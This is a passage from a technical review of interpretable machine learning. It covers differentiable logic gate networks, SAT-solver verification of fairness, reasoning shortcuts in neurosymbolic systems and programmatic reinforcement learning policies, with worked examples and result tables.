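Gradient descent can also learn explicit programs in the form of digital circuits, and these can be far larger than GLIDR's 1,896 rules. One logic gate network has 61 million Boolean gates, each of which takes two bits and outputs one. In TerpreT, gradient descent could hardly find a full adder with five gates, but there it had to choose the wires as well as the gates, and the circuit had to be correct in every case. In the basic logic gate network, the wiring is random and stays fixed, so training only chooses the gates, and a classifier can be useful without being right every time.

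Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, introduced the method. Two bits can arrive in four combinations, and a gate may output 0 or 1 for each, so there are 2^4 = 16 possible gates. They include AND, OR and XOR ("one or the other but not both"), as well as trivial ones such as "always 0" and "pass the first input through". Each node holds 16 weights, one per gate, and a softmax turns them into probabilities. During training the bits become numbers between 0 and 1, and each gate becomes a formula:

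- a AND b = ab
- a OR b = a + b − ab
- a XOR b = a + b − 2ab

With inputs of 0.9 and 0.8, AND gives 0.72, OR gives 0.98 and XOR gives 0.26. A node with a probability of 0.4 on XOR, 0.3 on AND and 0.3 on OR outputs the weighted average, 0.4 × 0.26 + 0.3 × 0.72 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.61.

When training ends, each node keeps only the gate with the largest weight. The nodes in the last layer are divided into groups, one per class, and the network predicts the class whose group outputs the most 1s.

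### What rounding does to the answer

The node above keeps XOR, which lowers its output from 0.61 to 0.26. The finished circuit also runs on bits, so the inputs 0.9 and 0.8 both become 1. XOR of two 1s is 0, so the node, which had leaned toward 1, now outputs 0. If enough nodes do this, the predicted class changes.

Petersen and colleagues found that rounding reduced accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The loss can be larger on harder images. *Mind the Gap* (Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) reports a discretisation gap, the difference in accuracy between the relaxed network and the rounded one, of about 3 points on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. Its remedy uses the same noisy softmax as the Neural Language Interpreter, but runs each node with a single gate during training. Gradients are still computed as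 if the node were a mixture. This cut the gap by 98% and made training 4.5 times faster. However, committing to single choices early can lead to worse results. In *Differentiable Logic Synthesis* (2026), a similar method settled on the wrong operations in a set of Boolean tasks and did not improve beyond 88.5% accuracy, while a soft choice that sharpened gradually reached 100%.

Part of the trouble is that the 16 gates overlap. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a node with weights of 0.4 on "first input", 0.3 on "second input" and 0.3 on OR. For the input pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11, the node outputs 0, 0.6, 0.7 and 1. Those outputs are closest to OR, but the gate with the most weight is "first input", which outputs 0 for 01 where OR outputs 1. Rüttgers and colleagues replaced the 16 weights with four, one for each input pair,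 and rounded each to 0 or 1 separately, which gives OR. When they made a convolutional network five times deeper, the four-weight version was more than 1.3 times as accurate as the original on CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 categories, mainly because the original lost so much accuracy in rounding.

Closing the gap doesn't guarantee a good circuit. In *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Gerlach (2026) proves that the rounded circuit can be wrong even when every gate is almost certain. In a numerical version of the construction, the right answer is 10, and the network adds up the outputs of 1,000 nodes, each 99% "always 0" and 1% "always 1". Each relaxed node outputs 0.01, so the total is 10. Rounding turns every node into "always 0", and the total becomes 0. Setting any ten nodes to "always 1" would give the right answer, but rounding each node separately provides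 no basis for doing so.

In Gerlach's experiments on CIFAR-10, the weight a gate gave to its top logic function was a poor predictor of how much fixing the gate to that function would hurt the network. Setting every gate to its highest-weighted function partway through training, then continuing to train, worked about as well as more elaborate methods. On one design, it gave 66.4% accuracy, compared with 64.6% for rounding the gates at the end.

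The gap matters less to an auditor because the rounded circuit is the program that runs. Rounding may reduce accuracy, but the diagram still describes the classifier completely. In *Silicon Aware Neural Networks*, Fieldhouse and Tang (2026) turned such a network into a chip layout, gate by gate. It has 18 layers of 4,000 gates, and in simulation it classified 41.8 million digits a second with 97% accuracy.

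### Image classifiers

Random wiring works poorly for photographs because a gate may combine two pixels from opposite corners. *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2024) replaces most of the random wiring with small trees of gates. Each tree takes input from one patch of the image and is repeated across all patches, as in ordinary image networks.

Vanishing gradients were another problem. Each of the 16 gates has an exact opposite, and with random starting weights their contributions to the gradient largely cancel, so little of it reaches the early layers. Starting every node with about 90% of its weight on the gate that passes the first input through preserves the gradient. Without this step, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 76.2%.

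| Task | Design | Gates | Accuracy after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Random wiring | 48,000 | 97.69% |
| MNIST | Random wiring | 384,000 | 98.47% |
| MNIST | Convolutional | 147,000 | 98.46% |
| MNIST | Convolutional | 1.27 million | 99.35% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random wiring | 48,000 | 51.27% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random wiring | 5.12 million | 62.14% |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 3.08 million | 71.01% |
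| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 16.0 million | 80.17% |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 61.0 million | 86.29% |

These circuits are small for hardware. A binary neural network as accurate as the largest of them needs 1.78 billion gates, and the most accurate network in Petersen and colleagues' comparison, at 91%, needs 87 billion.

These networks are large for a human reader. At one second per gate, without a break, a person would need 13 hours to look through the smallest network in the table and almost two years for the largest. The convolutional counts overstate the work somewhat, because they include every copy of a repeated tree. But looking at a gate isn't enough to understand it, because the network's inputs are bits from pixel values rather than features like "has wheels". In *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks* (2026), each colour value of each pixel becomes 31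 bits that record which thresholds it exceeds, so a CIFAR-10 image enters the circuit as 95,232 bits.

The gates themselves don't make the network much easier to read either. In a four-layer network that Petersen and colleagues examined in 2022, the most common gates in the last layer were XOR and XNOR. With XOR, whether a 1 on one input counts for or against a class depends on the other input, so no branch of the circuit has a meaning of its own.

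### Tables of data

Networks for tabular data can be thousands of times smaller. Petersen and colleagues' original design matched logistic regression on Adult, a census dataset used to predict income, with 1,280 gates and 84.8% accuracy. On the MONK problems, three classic puzzles about classifying robots by their features, it used between 72 and 144 gates. Even a network this small can be much longer than the rule it learns. In the first puzzle, the network used 144 gates to learn perfectly that a robot qualifies if its head and body have the same shape or its jacket is red.

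Learning the wiring makes circuits tidier. *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks for Tabular Regression* (Yue and Jha, 2025) describes networks in which training also chooses which two inputs each gate receives and where to set thresholds on the raw data, such as "age above 40". Software then simplifies the resulting expressions.

Suh and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, give an example of reading a logic-gate network. Their network for detecting hepatitis C uses four of the 12 available measurements and appears, from its reported accuracy of 93.6%, to perform 22 operations (comparisons, gates and sums). For one patient, it counted eight votes for "disease" and seven for "healthy". Tracing the disease votes back to the inputs gave three reasons: the enzyme ALP was above 40.6, AST was below 55.1 and GGT was below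 about 36.

A person can follow the trace and also object to it. Liver inflammation usually raises AST, so a doctor would want to know why a low value counts toward disease. The trace also omits the seven opposing votes. Suh and Jha's model diagnosed this patient correctly, but they did not test whether doctors find such traces useful.

### What distillation loses

Suh and Jha mainly investigated whether distillation from an ordinary neural network (the teacher) could improve a logic network (the student). Distillation trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities as well as the true labels. A label records only that a patient is ill, while the teacher might put the chance at 70%, which gives the student a finer signal. They tried four variants on 20 datasets and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class.

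The headline gains are large in places. On a liver dataset accuracy rose from 59.4% to 74.9%, and on two datasets the distilled network beat both its teacher and the undistilled network. But these figures take the best of the four variants on each dataset, judged by test accuracy. Averaging their table over all 20 datasets gives a soberer result:

| Network | Mean balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neural network teacher | 85.5% |
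| Logic network, no distillation | 76.9% |
| Logic network, each distillation variant on its own | 76.4% to 77.9% |
| Logic network, best variant picked for each dataset | 79.9% |

Choosing one variant in advance would gain at most a point and still leave the network more than seven points behind the teacher. The gap varies widely between datasets. The best distilled network came within a point of the teacher on heart failure and on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending. But it reached only 75.5% on recognising letters, against the teacher's 97.0%, and 56.8% on a dataset called PDAC, against the teacher's 83.7%. On stroke, every variant did worse than no distillation.

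In return, the user gets a much smaller program. In the variant that produced the hepatitis network, half of the networks needed 62 operations or fewer. The diabetes network needed nine operations and scored 85.8%, while its teacher used 15,600 and scored 94.9%.

### Asking a solver instead

It may be possible to prove properties of a circuit even if nobody can read it. Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, used a SAT solver, a program that either finds values that make a Boolean formula true or proves that there are none. A logic gate network is already Boolean, so it translates directly into such a formula.

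They checked two properties, both about pairs of inputs. Global fairness requires that two people who differ only in a sensitive attribute, such as gender or ethnicity, receive the same classification. Global robustness requires the same for two people whose numerical features differ slightly and whose other features match. "Global" means that the property covers every possible pair, including people who appear in no dataset. Both have the form

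for all x and x′: if x and x′ are similar and conf(x) > κ, then class(x) = class(x′)

Confidence is the winning class's share of all the votes, so the hepatitis patient's eight votes out of 15 would give 0.53. To check the property, Kresse and colleagues write the circuit into the formula twice, once for each person. They then require that the two inputs be similar, that the first prediction be confident enough and that the predictions differ. Any solution the solver finds describes two specific people whom the network treats unequally. If the solver proves that there is no solution, the property holds.

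The networks had three layers of 50 to 300 gates. The datasets were German Credit, Law School, COMPAS, Adult and a version of Adult with five income brackets. On Adult, accuracy was 82.6% with 150 output gates and 83.4% with 300. Kresse and colleagues report that most of their smallest networks matched or beat the conventional networks from an earlier verification study.

Individual fairness queries took under ten seconds on two example networks, one of the largest for COMPAS and one of the smallest for German Credit. The researchers also searched for the lowest confidence threshold above which each network was fair on gender or ethnicity. The search finished within eight hours for every network except the German Credit networks with more than 100 gates per layer, most of which timed out.

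The guarantee applies only when the network's confidence is above the threshold, which may never happen. When they let the numerical features in the Adult dataset shift by four or five steps, no possible input reached the confidence at which the network was robust. They deserve credit for checking this, since the earlier study did not include this check.

These circuits show that a program can be explicit without being readable. A network of 900 randomly wired gates has no hidden parts, and a solver can settle a question about every possible pair of applicants, but a person would learn very little from the diagram. The solver is also limited to questions someone thought to ask, whereas a reader could notice AST in the hepatitis trace without having suspected it beforehand.

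It is less clear how much easier networks of logic gates are to verify than ordinary networks. Kresse and colleagues cite a study of conventional networks with similar accuracy on Adult and German Credit, in which the verifier either found counterexamples or timed out, and never produced a proof. But they did not run a direct comparison, because they could not reproduce the running times of the closest earlier method.

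The solver's running time depends on more than the number of gates. Adding output gates slowed it much more than adding gates to the early layers, which barely slowed it, and numerical inputs seemed to slow it too. Such searches can take exponentially long in the worst case, and most of the German Credit networks that timed out on gender had between 450 and 900 gates. The largest CIFAR-10 circuit has 61 million gates, and Kresse and colleagues leave complex image classifiers to future work.

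## Can readable rules be trusted when a neural network supplies their inputs?

A person reading the CIFAR-10 circuits would get stuck at the first gate, because its inputs are pixel thresholds. A neurosymbolic hybrid avoids this by using a neural network to turn the pixels into named symbols, such as "this image is a 3" or "there is a pedestrian", and passing them to an explicit program, which can then be very short. *DeepProbLog* (2018) introduced the best-known design, a logic programming language in which a neural network supplies the probabilities of some facts.

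The standard demonstration is adding two handwritten digits. Each training example is a pair of images with their total, and neither image has a label of its own. In *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019), the program for this task is a single rule:

```
addition(X, Y, Z)  if  digit(X, A) and digit(Y, B) and Z = A + B
```

For each image, the network gives a probability for every digit from 0 to 9. The program then works out the probability of each total as TerpreT's interpreter does when it adds two uncertain integers:

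P(total = z) = Σ P(first = a) · P(second = b), over all pairs (a, b) with a + b = z

Suppose the network gives the first image a 0.7 chance of being a 3 and a 0.3 chance of being a 5, and the second image a 0.4 chance of being a 3 and a 0.6 chance of being a 5. If the correct total is 8, the digits could be 3 then 5, which has probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, or 5 then 3, which has probability 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The total of 8 therefore has probability 0.54, and the loss is −ln 0.54 ≈ 0.62.

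"3 then 5" accounts for 78% of that 0.54, so gradient descent raises the probability that the first image is a 3 from 0.70 toward 0.78, and that the second is a 5 from 0.60 toward 0.78. Training changes only the network's weights, not the rule. After enough examples, the system adds unseen pairs of digits with about 97% accuracy.

### Longer sums

A sum of n digits has 10^n possible readings. DeepProbLog compiles the rule into a circuit that reuses the results of repeated calculations, but in the worst case the work still grows exponentially. *Scallop* (2023) describes a language based on Datalog, a simpler relative of the logic language Prolog. The language attaches a tag to every fact and lets the programmer choose how tags combine as the program derives new facts. One option keeps only the k most probable derivations, which saves time but gives an approximate answer.

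These methods still perform poorly on long sums. In tests reported in *CTSketch* (2025), Scallop scored 88.9% on sums of four digits and 8.4% on sums of 16. DeepSoftLog, another hybrid, scored 94.1% on four digits and 2.2% on 16. Both ran out of time at 64. A digit reader that is right 99% of the time would read all 16 digits correctly in 85% of cases, so the drop in accuracy at 16 comes from the training method, not the difficulty of the images.

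Later work tries to reduce the computation in several ways. *Lobster* (Biberstein and Devietti, 2025) runs the symbolic part on graphics processors and was on average 5.3 times faster than Scallop across eight applications. In *DPNL* (2026), exact calculation took 6.1 seconds per example when adding two four-digit numbers. A version that can stop early took 0.27 seconds, and its accuracy was within a percentage point of the exact method's roughly 82%. *DeepProofLog* (2025) matches the accuracy of exact systems with much less training time, and *Casper* (2026) includes tests on sums of up to 1,024 digits.

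### How a network can learn every symbol backwards

The rule for addition is plainly correct, but "digit(X, 3)" is true of whatever images the network assigns to 3. The programmer chose the name, and nothing in the training data ties it to images of 3s.

Take a program that computes the XOR of two handwritten bits, trained only on the answers. Suppose the network reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0:

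| True bits | Correct answer | Bits the network reports | Program's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Every answer is right even though every bit the neural network supplies is wrong. The loss is zero, so gradient descent changes nothing, and more data of the same kind will not help because the table already covers every case.

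This is a reasoning shortcut. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, define it as a way of assigning symbols to inputs that fits the training data as well as possible but differs from the true assignment. They also show how to count the shortcuts. Let g be the true symbols for an input and let α be a function that replaces them with other symbols. Then, leaving aside mixtures of several readings,

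number of shortcuts = (number of functions α for which program(α(g)) = program(g) on every g in the training data) − 1

If a single network reads both bits together, it can map each of the four true pairs to any of four pairs, so there are 4^4 = 256 possible functions. A function fits the data if it maps each pair to one with the same XOR. Each pair has two such options, so 2^4 = 16 functions fit. Subtracting the correct reading leaves 15 shortcuts. If the network instead reads each bit separately with the same weights, it has only four options: read the bits correctly, invert them, always output 0, or always output 1. Of these, only inversion is a shortcut.

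The number of possible confusions grows quickly. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a review by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), uses a simplified driving task with three symbols: green light, red light and pedestrian. Of the eight combinations, one means "go" and seven mean "stop". An unrestricted network can confuse those seven in 7^7 = 823,543 ways without making a wrong decision.

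One of these ways is for the network to report a red light whenever there is a pedestrian. The car stops, as it should, but gives a red light as the reason. If someone then reuses the network in an ambulance, with a new rule that allows it to pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive on when there are pedestrians in the road, even though both rules are readable and correct.

### When shortcuts arise

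Marconato, Vergari and colleagues trace the count to four things: the program, the training data, the training objective and the network's architecture.

A shortcut is possible only if the program gives the same answer for at least two combinations of symbols. With two bits, the program "twice the first plus the second" gives a different answer for each combination, so a network that always answers correctly must have read the bits correctly. The program "first or second" gives 1 for three of the four combinations, so a network can confuse those three and still answer correctly.

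Even for addition, whether a network learns to read digits correctly depends on the training data. If the only examples are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, a network can read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 and still get both totals right. Two more examples, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, rule this out. To get 10, the network must read the image of a 5 as 5. Then 4 + 5 = 9 fixes 4, 5 + 3 = 8 fixes 3, and 3 + 2 = 5 fixes 2.

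The training objective matters because it can penalise more than wrong answers. If the network must also be able to redraw the image from its symbols, it can no longer read a 2 and a 5 as the same digit, but it can still consistently swap the two because doing so loses no information.

The network's architecture limits which misreadings it can learn. A network that processes both digits together can output them in the wrong order without changing the total, while one that reads each image separately can't. To rule out misreadings when one reader is shared across all the images, the program must give different answers when every symbol is 0, when every symbol is 1, and so on. Addition meets this condition because 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 all differ, but XOR doesn't, because it gives 0 for both 0, 0 and 1, 1. This is why digit addition, the field's favourite demonstration, is unusually safe in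 its standard form.

*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) separately treats a cruder kind of failure. A constraint of the form "if P then Q" holds whenever P is false, so a network can satisfy it on every image by never reporting P, without having to learn what Q means.

### How often it happens

Even if shortcuts exist, training may not find them. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues tested whether it does, using three hybrids: DeepProbLog; Logic Tensor Networks, which turn the rules into formulas over degrees of truth; and Semantic Loss, which uses the rules only as a penalty during training. The training data contained every possible combination of symbols. For each hybrid, they collected 30 runs that reached a nearly perfect fit and checked what the symbols meant.

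With each of the three hybrids, all 30 runs learned a shortcut on the XOR of three bits. On digit addition, the share of runs that learned one was 96.7% for DeepProbLog, 82.9% for Semantic Loss and 100% for Logic Tensor Networks. All of these figures fell to 0% when the researchers made the networks handle each symbol separately. The XOR result depends on the number of bits, though. If a shared network inverts every bit it reads, the XOR of three bits comes out wrong, which exposes the error, but the XOR of two bits is still correct.

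Separate reading was not enough when the data left out some combinations. In one task, the training set contained 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with only even digits and eight with only odd ones. In another, the network was trained on just three pairs and had to predict their sum, their product or both. The researchers also used BDD-OIA, a set of real driving scenes with 21 symbols and four possible actions. The table shows DeepProbLog's F1 scores. F1 combines the share of reported cases that are real with the share of real cases that are reported, and a perfect score is 100.

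| Task | Training | Answers | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd pairs | Answers only | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Even or odd pairs | With symbol labels | 84.9 | 0.1 |
| Even or odd pairs | With symbol labels and an entropy penalty | 91.9 | 88.0 |
| Even or odd pairs | With both of these and redrawing | 95.4 | 96.2 |
| Three pairs | Sum only | 68.1 | 0.0 |
| Three pairs | Product only | 100.0 | 37.6 |
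| Three pairs | Sum and product | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Driving | Answers only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Driving | With an entropy penalty | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Driving | With symbol labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |

The entropy penalty encourages the network to use all the symbols about equally often. On the first task, Semantic Loss scored 99.3 on answers and 0.2 on symbols, so someone who looked only at the answers would have thought it nearly perfect.

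In the driving task, a network can misread a symbol simply because the image is hard or the labels are poor. Even a network trained directly on the symbol labels scored only 60.3, so that is a fairer baseline for DeepProbLog's 39.4 than a perfect score. The 21-point gap is still large for a system whose main attraction is that people can follow its reasoning.

### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to label the symbols by hand. In the worst case, the labels must cover every combination of symbols, because a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations and misclassify symbols in the rest. Labelling also lowered DeepProbLog's accuracy on the driving task by three points. A variant that takes less work is to label only a few examples of each symbol and classify new inputs by their similarity to these. It works if the network's internal representations of each symbol form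 separate clusters. In their review, Marconato and colleagues list four remedies tried on the driving task, including these two, and none removed every shortcut.

Training on several tasks at once can rule out misread symbols without anyone labelling them, because a misreading must give correct answers in every program to go undetected. The right tasks are hard to find, though. For the two examples 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, also asking which digit is larger still leaves a shortcut: read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 4 and 2 as 1. The review recommends asking for the product instead and states that only the correct reading gets both the sum and the product right, but in these two examples, swapping 4 with 5 and 3 with 2 also gets both right, because the order of the digits doesn't matter. Adding the example 5 + 5 = 10 would expose the first swap but not the second. Since even specialists can miss a shortcut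 in a problem with four digits, it makes sense to count shortcuts by computer. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) provides a tool that estimates their number before anyone trains a network.

Another approach accepts that some shortcuts will remain and tries to make the network uncertain about the symbols they affect. Ordinary hybrids usually assign high confidence to symbols they get wrong. Most also treat the symbols as independent, so they can't represent the right kind of uncertainty. In the XOR task, a network that is shown a 1 and a 0, and has no way to determine whether it is inverting them, should give "1, 0" and "0, 1" a probability of 0.5 each. If it treats the bits as independent, it can only give each bit a 0.5 chance of being 1. That puts 0.25 on "1, 1" and 0.25 on "0, 0", so the program gives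 the wrong answer half the time.

*BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) describes a method that trains several networks and rewards them for assigning different symbols to the same input while still answering correctly. The networks agree when only one assignment fits the data, but disagree when several do, which makes their averaged prediction less certain. Five to ten networks were enough in the experiments, and training time grows in proportion to their number. The method shows an auditor which symbols to distrust and which to label first, though it doesn't correct any of them.

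### Learning the rules as well

The hybrids described so far start with a correct program. Others learn the program and the symbols together, which would be far more useful where nobody knows the rules.

*Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023) presents the Deep Concept Reasoner, which generates a new rule for every input. For each symbol, one network determines whether it is relevant and another determines whether it should be negated. The rule for recognising a banana might leave out "soft" and be "yellow and not round". The system then evaluates the rule on the symbols' truth values. On digit addition it scored 97.4% without being given the rule, while four systems that had the rule scored between 97.2% and 98.0%.

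The rules it found for addition are correct but much less compact than DeepProbLog's. One of them is "the total is 17 if the first digit is 9 and the second is 8". Covering every total takes 100 such digit pairs, and the list would not help anyone add longer numbers. Barbiero and colleagues can join the rules from the training data into one formula, but they acknowledge that the formula may not match the model's reasoning exactly. The networks that generate the rules remain unreadable, so a new input may produce a rule that no auditor has seen.

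*Logic of Hypotheses* (Bizzaro and Daniele, 2025) instead learns one fixed formula. It adds a "choice" operator to ordinary logic, so that "[a, b] and [c, d]" stands for four possible formulas, and gradient descent picks one. A user can leave open the whole formula or only the parts in doubt. The system computes "and" as the smaller of two truth values and "or" as the larger. This removes the discretisation gap, so the formula a person reads makes exactly the same decisions as the trained model. For example, 0.8 and 0.6 give 0.6, which rounds to 1, and rounding the inputs first also gives 1. Multiplying them would give 0.48, which rounds to 0. Across 12 tabular datasets, the system's average F1 score was 0.85, compared with 0.89 for a neural network. It did much worse on recognising letters, at 0.77 against 0.93.

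Bizzaro and Daniele also tested the system on pictures of finished tic-tac-toe games, with handwritten digits in place of the noughts, crosses and blanks. The only label was whether X had won. In 4 of 30 runs, the system found the exact formula, a list of the eight winning lines. The formula's symbols had no names until after training, when the researchers named them by checking which digits made each of the network's outputs respond.

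Naming symbols afterwards works if the network has kept them distinct and only shuffled them, but not if it has merged two of them, because no single name is then right. Learning the rules also introduces new errors, in which the answers are right even though the symbols, the rule or both are wrong. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) calls these errors joint reasoning shortcuts.

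Suppose the task is to say whether the sum of two digits is odd, and the training data never include an even digit followed by an odd one. A network could output 1 for an odd digit and 0 for an even one, and the system could learn the rule "first minus second". This rule fits all the training data, giving 0 for two even digits, 0 for two odd digits and 1 for odd then even. For even then odd, it gives −1 instead of 1. Labelling the symbols would not have prevented this error, because the symbols are already correct and the mistake is in the rule.

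Joint shortcuts can vastly outnumber ordinary ones. Bortolotti and colleagues found that existing methods often failed to recover the right symbols and rules, even with several remedies combined. Learning both the symbols and the rules therefore makes the problem worse, except in the harmless cases where renaming the symbols fixes every error.

### What the auditor has checked

An auditor who has read DeepProbLog's rule knows that the total will be right whenever the network classifies both digits correctly. Reading a driving program can likewise show that the car will never choose to move forward while its own symbols include a red light, and shortcuts don't weaken that guarantee. With Semantic Loss, the auditor knows less, because the trained network answers without using the rule and may break it.

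None of this covers the step from the image to the symbol. A formal proof that the car stops for every pedestrian is only about the "pedestrian" symbol, so it remains valid even if the network outputs that symbol for something else. Programs that control agents have the same problem when an object detector supplies their inputs.

Checking that step requires labelled images, which hybrids were meant to do without. Some checks that don't need labels miss shortcuts. One of *Casper*'s tests checks whether the predicted digits add up to the predicted total, but wrong digits can pass. Measuring whether the network merges symbols does not detect an inverted XOR. Training several networks and comparing their symbols is better, because disagreement shows that more than one reading fits the data, but the networks may all agree on the same wrong reading. Even with labels, the auditor learns only how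 the network behaved on the test images, so auditing this half of the system is no different from testing any other neural network.

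## How well do learned readable programs control agents?

In a control task, an agent observes numbers that describe its situation, such as a car's speed and position, chooses an action and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Reinforcement learning trains policies by trial and error and usually stores them in neural networks, but a policy can also be an explicit program. The two kinds can be compared directly by their reward on the same task if they receive the same inputs, though their inputs often differ.

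Researchers obtain programmatic policies in three main ways. They can train a network and then search for a program that imitates it. They can train a relaxed program, extract its most probable structure and tune the result. Or they can push the relaxed program towards definite choices throughout training.

### Imitating a trained network

*Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) tested imitation in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. The programs could use only if-statements and PID controllers, standard engineering devices that correct an error according to its current size, accumulated total and rate of change. One program sets the target engine speed to 0.44 when the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track and 0.40 otherwise.

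A trained network first drives the car and supplies example actions. A brute-force search then proposes program structures, and an optimiser sets their constants to match the network's actions. The candidate that earns the most reward becomes the starting point for a further search. Verma and colleagues also had to supply a sketch, a partial program that narrows the search. Without one, they could not reliably find a program that completed a lap.

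VIPER, from *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018), trains a decision tree to imitate a neural network. A tree trained only on situations the network reached would soon make a mistake and end up in one it had no examples for. VIPER therefore lets the tree act, records what the network would have done in the situations the tree reached, and fits a new tree to all the data so far. It gives more weight to situations where a wrong action would do more harm. The trees can grow deep, and *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that although a computer can list the rules behind any decision of a deep tree, people can't do the calculation themselves.

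In the original racing experiments, the networks drove faster than the programs on the tracks they had trained on but crashed on new tracks, which the programs finished. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs finished because they drove slowly, so they trained new networks with half the reward for speed along the track. The table gives lap times in minutes and seconds, and the share of these cautious networks that finished each new track.

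| Track | Program | Network, original reward | Network, cautious reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 (76%) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 (69%) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 (100%) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 (100%) |

The networks trained on Aalborg support the suspicion because they beat the program on all three tracks and never failed, though only 4 of 15 had learned Aalborg. The networks trained on G-Track-1 don't support it, because they were slower than the program on every track and between a quarter and a third of them still failed on new tracks. Speed therefore can't be the whole explanation in their case.

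A second experiment used Karel, a grid world in which programs receive only simple facts, such as whether the next cell is clear. Earlier networks received the whole grid and mostly failed when it grew to 100 by 100 cells. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simpler network the same kind of sparse input as the programs, plus its own previous action. It scored perfectly on four of five tasks on the large grid, while the programs did so on two. The advantage researchers had credited to programs in Karel therefore came largely from the difference in inputs.

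### Training the program itself

*DiPRL* builds on an earlier method, π-PRL, which trains a relaxed program by gradient descent with no network to imitate. A program in its language is either an action or an if-else statement whose condition is a weighted sum of the observations. This one balances a pole on a moving cart and earns the maximum score of 500:

```
if −0.16 − 0.31·position − 2.1·velocity − 6.6·angle − 2.3·angular velocity > 0
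    push left
else
    push right
```

If the pole leans right by 0.1 radians and every other input is zero, the sum is −0.16 − 0.66 = −0.82, so the program pushes right, which moves the cart back under the pole. During training, a sigmoid function turns the sum into probabilities, here 0.31 for left and 0.69 for right, so that gradient descent can adjust the five numbers.

The structure is also relaxed, but gradient descent has only a handful of structures to choose from, because in this language a program's depth fixes its structure and the experiments allowed depths up to six. By comparison, even the easiest TerpreT task had about 10,000 possible programs. Gradient descent mostly learns the numbers inside the conditions, which it is well suited to do.

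π-PRL keeps the most probable depth at the end of training, replaces the soft conditions with hard ones, and then tunes the program further. This can go badly. On a task where a simulated half-cheetah jumps hurdles, the reward fell from 250 to −849 on extraction and recovered only to −444.

DiPRL adds a penalty on the entropy of the depths, where p(d) is the probability of depth d:

H = −Σ p(d) · ln p(d)

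The entropy H is 0 when one depth is certain and ln 6 = 1.79 when all six are equally likely. Training maximises the reward minus α(H − 0.18), where the target of 0.18 is a tenth of the maximum H. The coefficient α starts near zero, rises while H is above the target and falls when H is below it. A program split 90–10 between two depths has an H of 0.33, so α keeps rising; at 96–4, H is 0.17 and α falls. Training can thus explore several structures early on before settling on one. Setting the target to zero cut the score from 0.95 to 0.61 on DoorKey, where an agent must find a key and unlock a door, apparently because training settled on a structure too soon.

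The paper proves that extraction can discard at most 1 − e^(−H) of the probability, where H is the entropy. That is 16% at the target entropy, and average entropy finished far below the target on every task. But the bound covers only the choice of structure. On the hurdles, π-PRL also had almost all its probability on one structure before extraction, and its collapse came from hardening the conditions. DiPRL avoided that collapse, but the bound doesn't explain why.

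The table gives average rewards over three runs, and higher is better. PPO is a standard algorithm for training policy networks, and the VIPER trees imitate the PPO networks.

| Task | PPO network | VIPER tree | π-PRL | DiPRL | Average DiPRL depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balance a pole) | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 4.7 |
| Acrobot (swing up a pendulum) | −63 | −68 | −89 | −80 | 4.3 |
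| MountainCar (climb a hill) | −99 | −97 | −172 | −111 | 3.7 |
| DoorKey | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 4.7 |
| LunarLander (land a spacecraft) | 283 | 164 | 257 | 260 | 4.3 |
| HalfCheetah Hurdle | −780 | −1,107 | −444 | 724 | 1.7 |
| Pusher2D (push a puck) | −87 | −88 | −80 | −79 | 2.3 |
| Ant CrossMaze (walk through a maze) | −657 | −997 | −224 | 220 | 2.7 |

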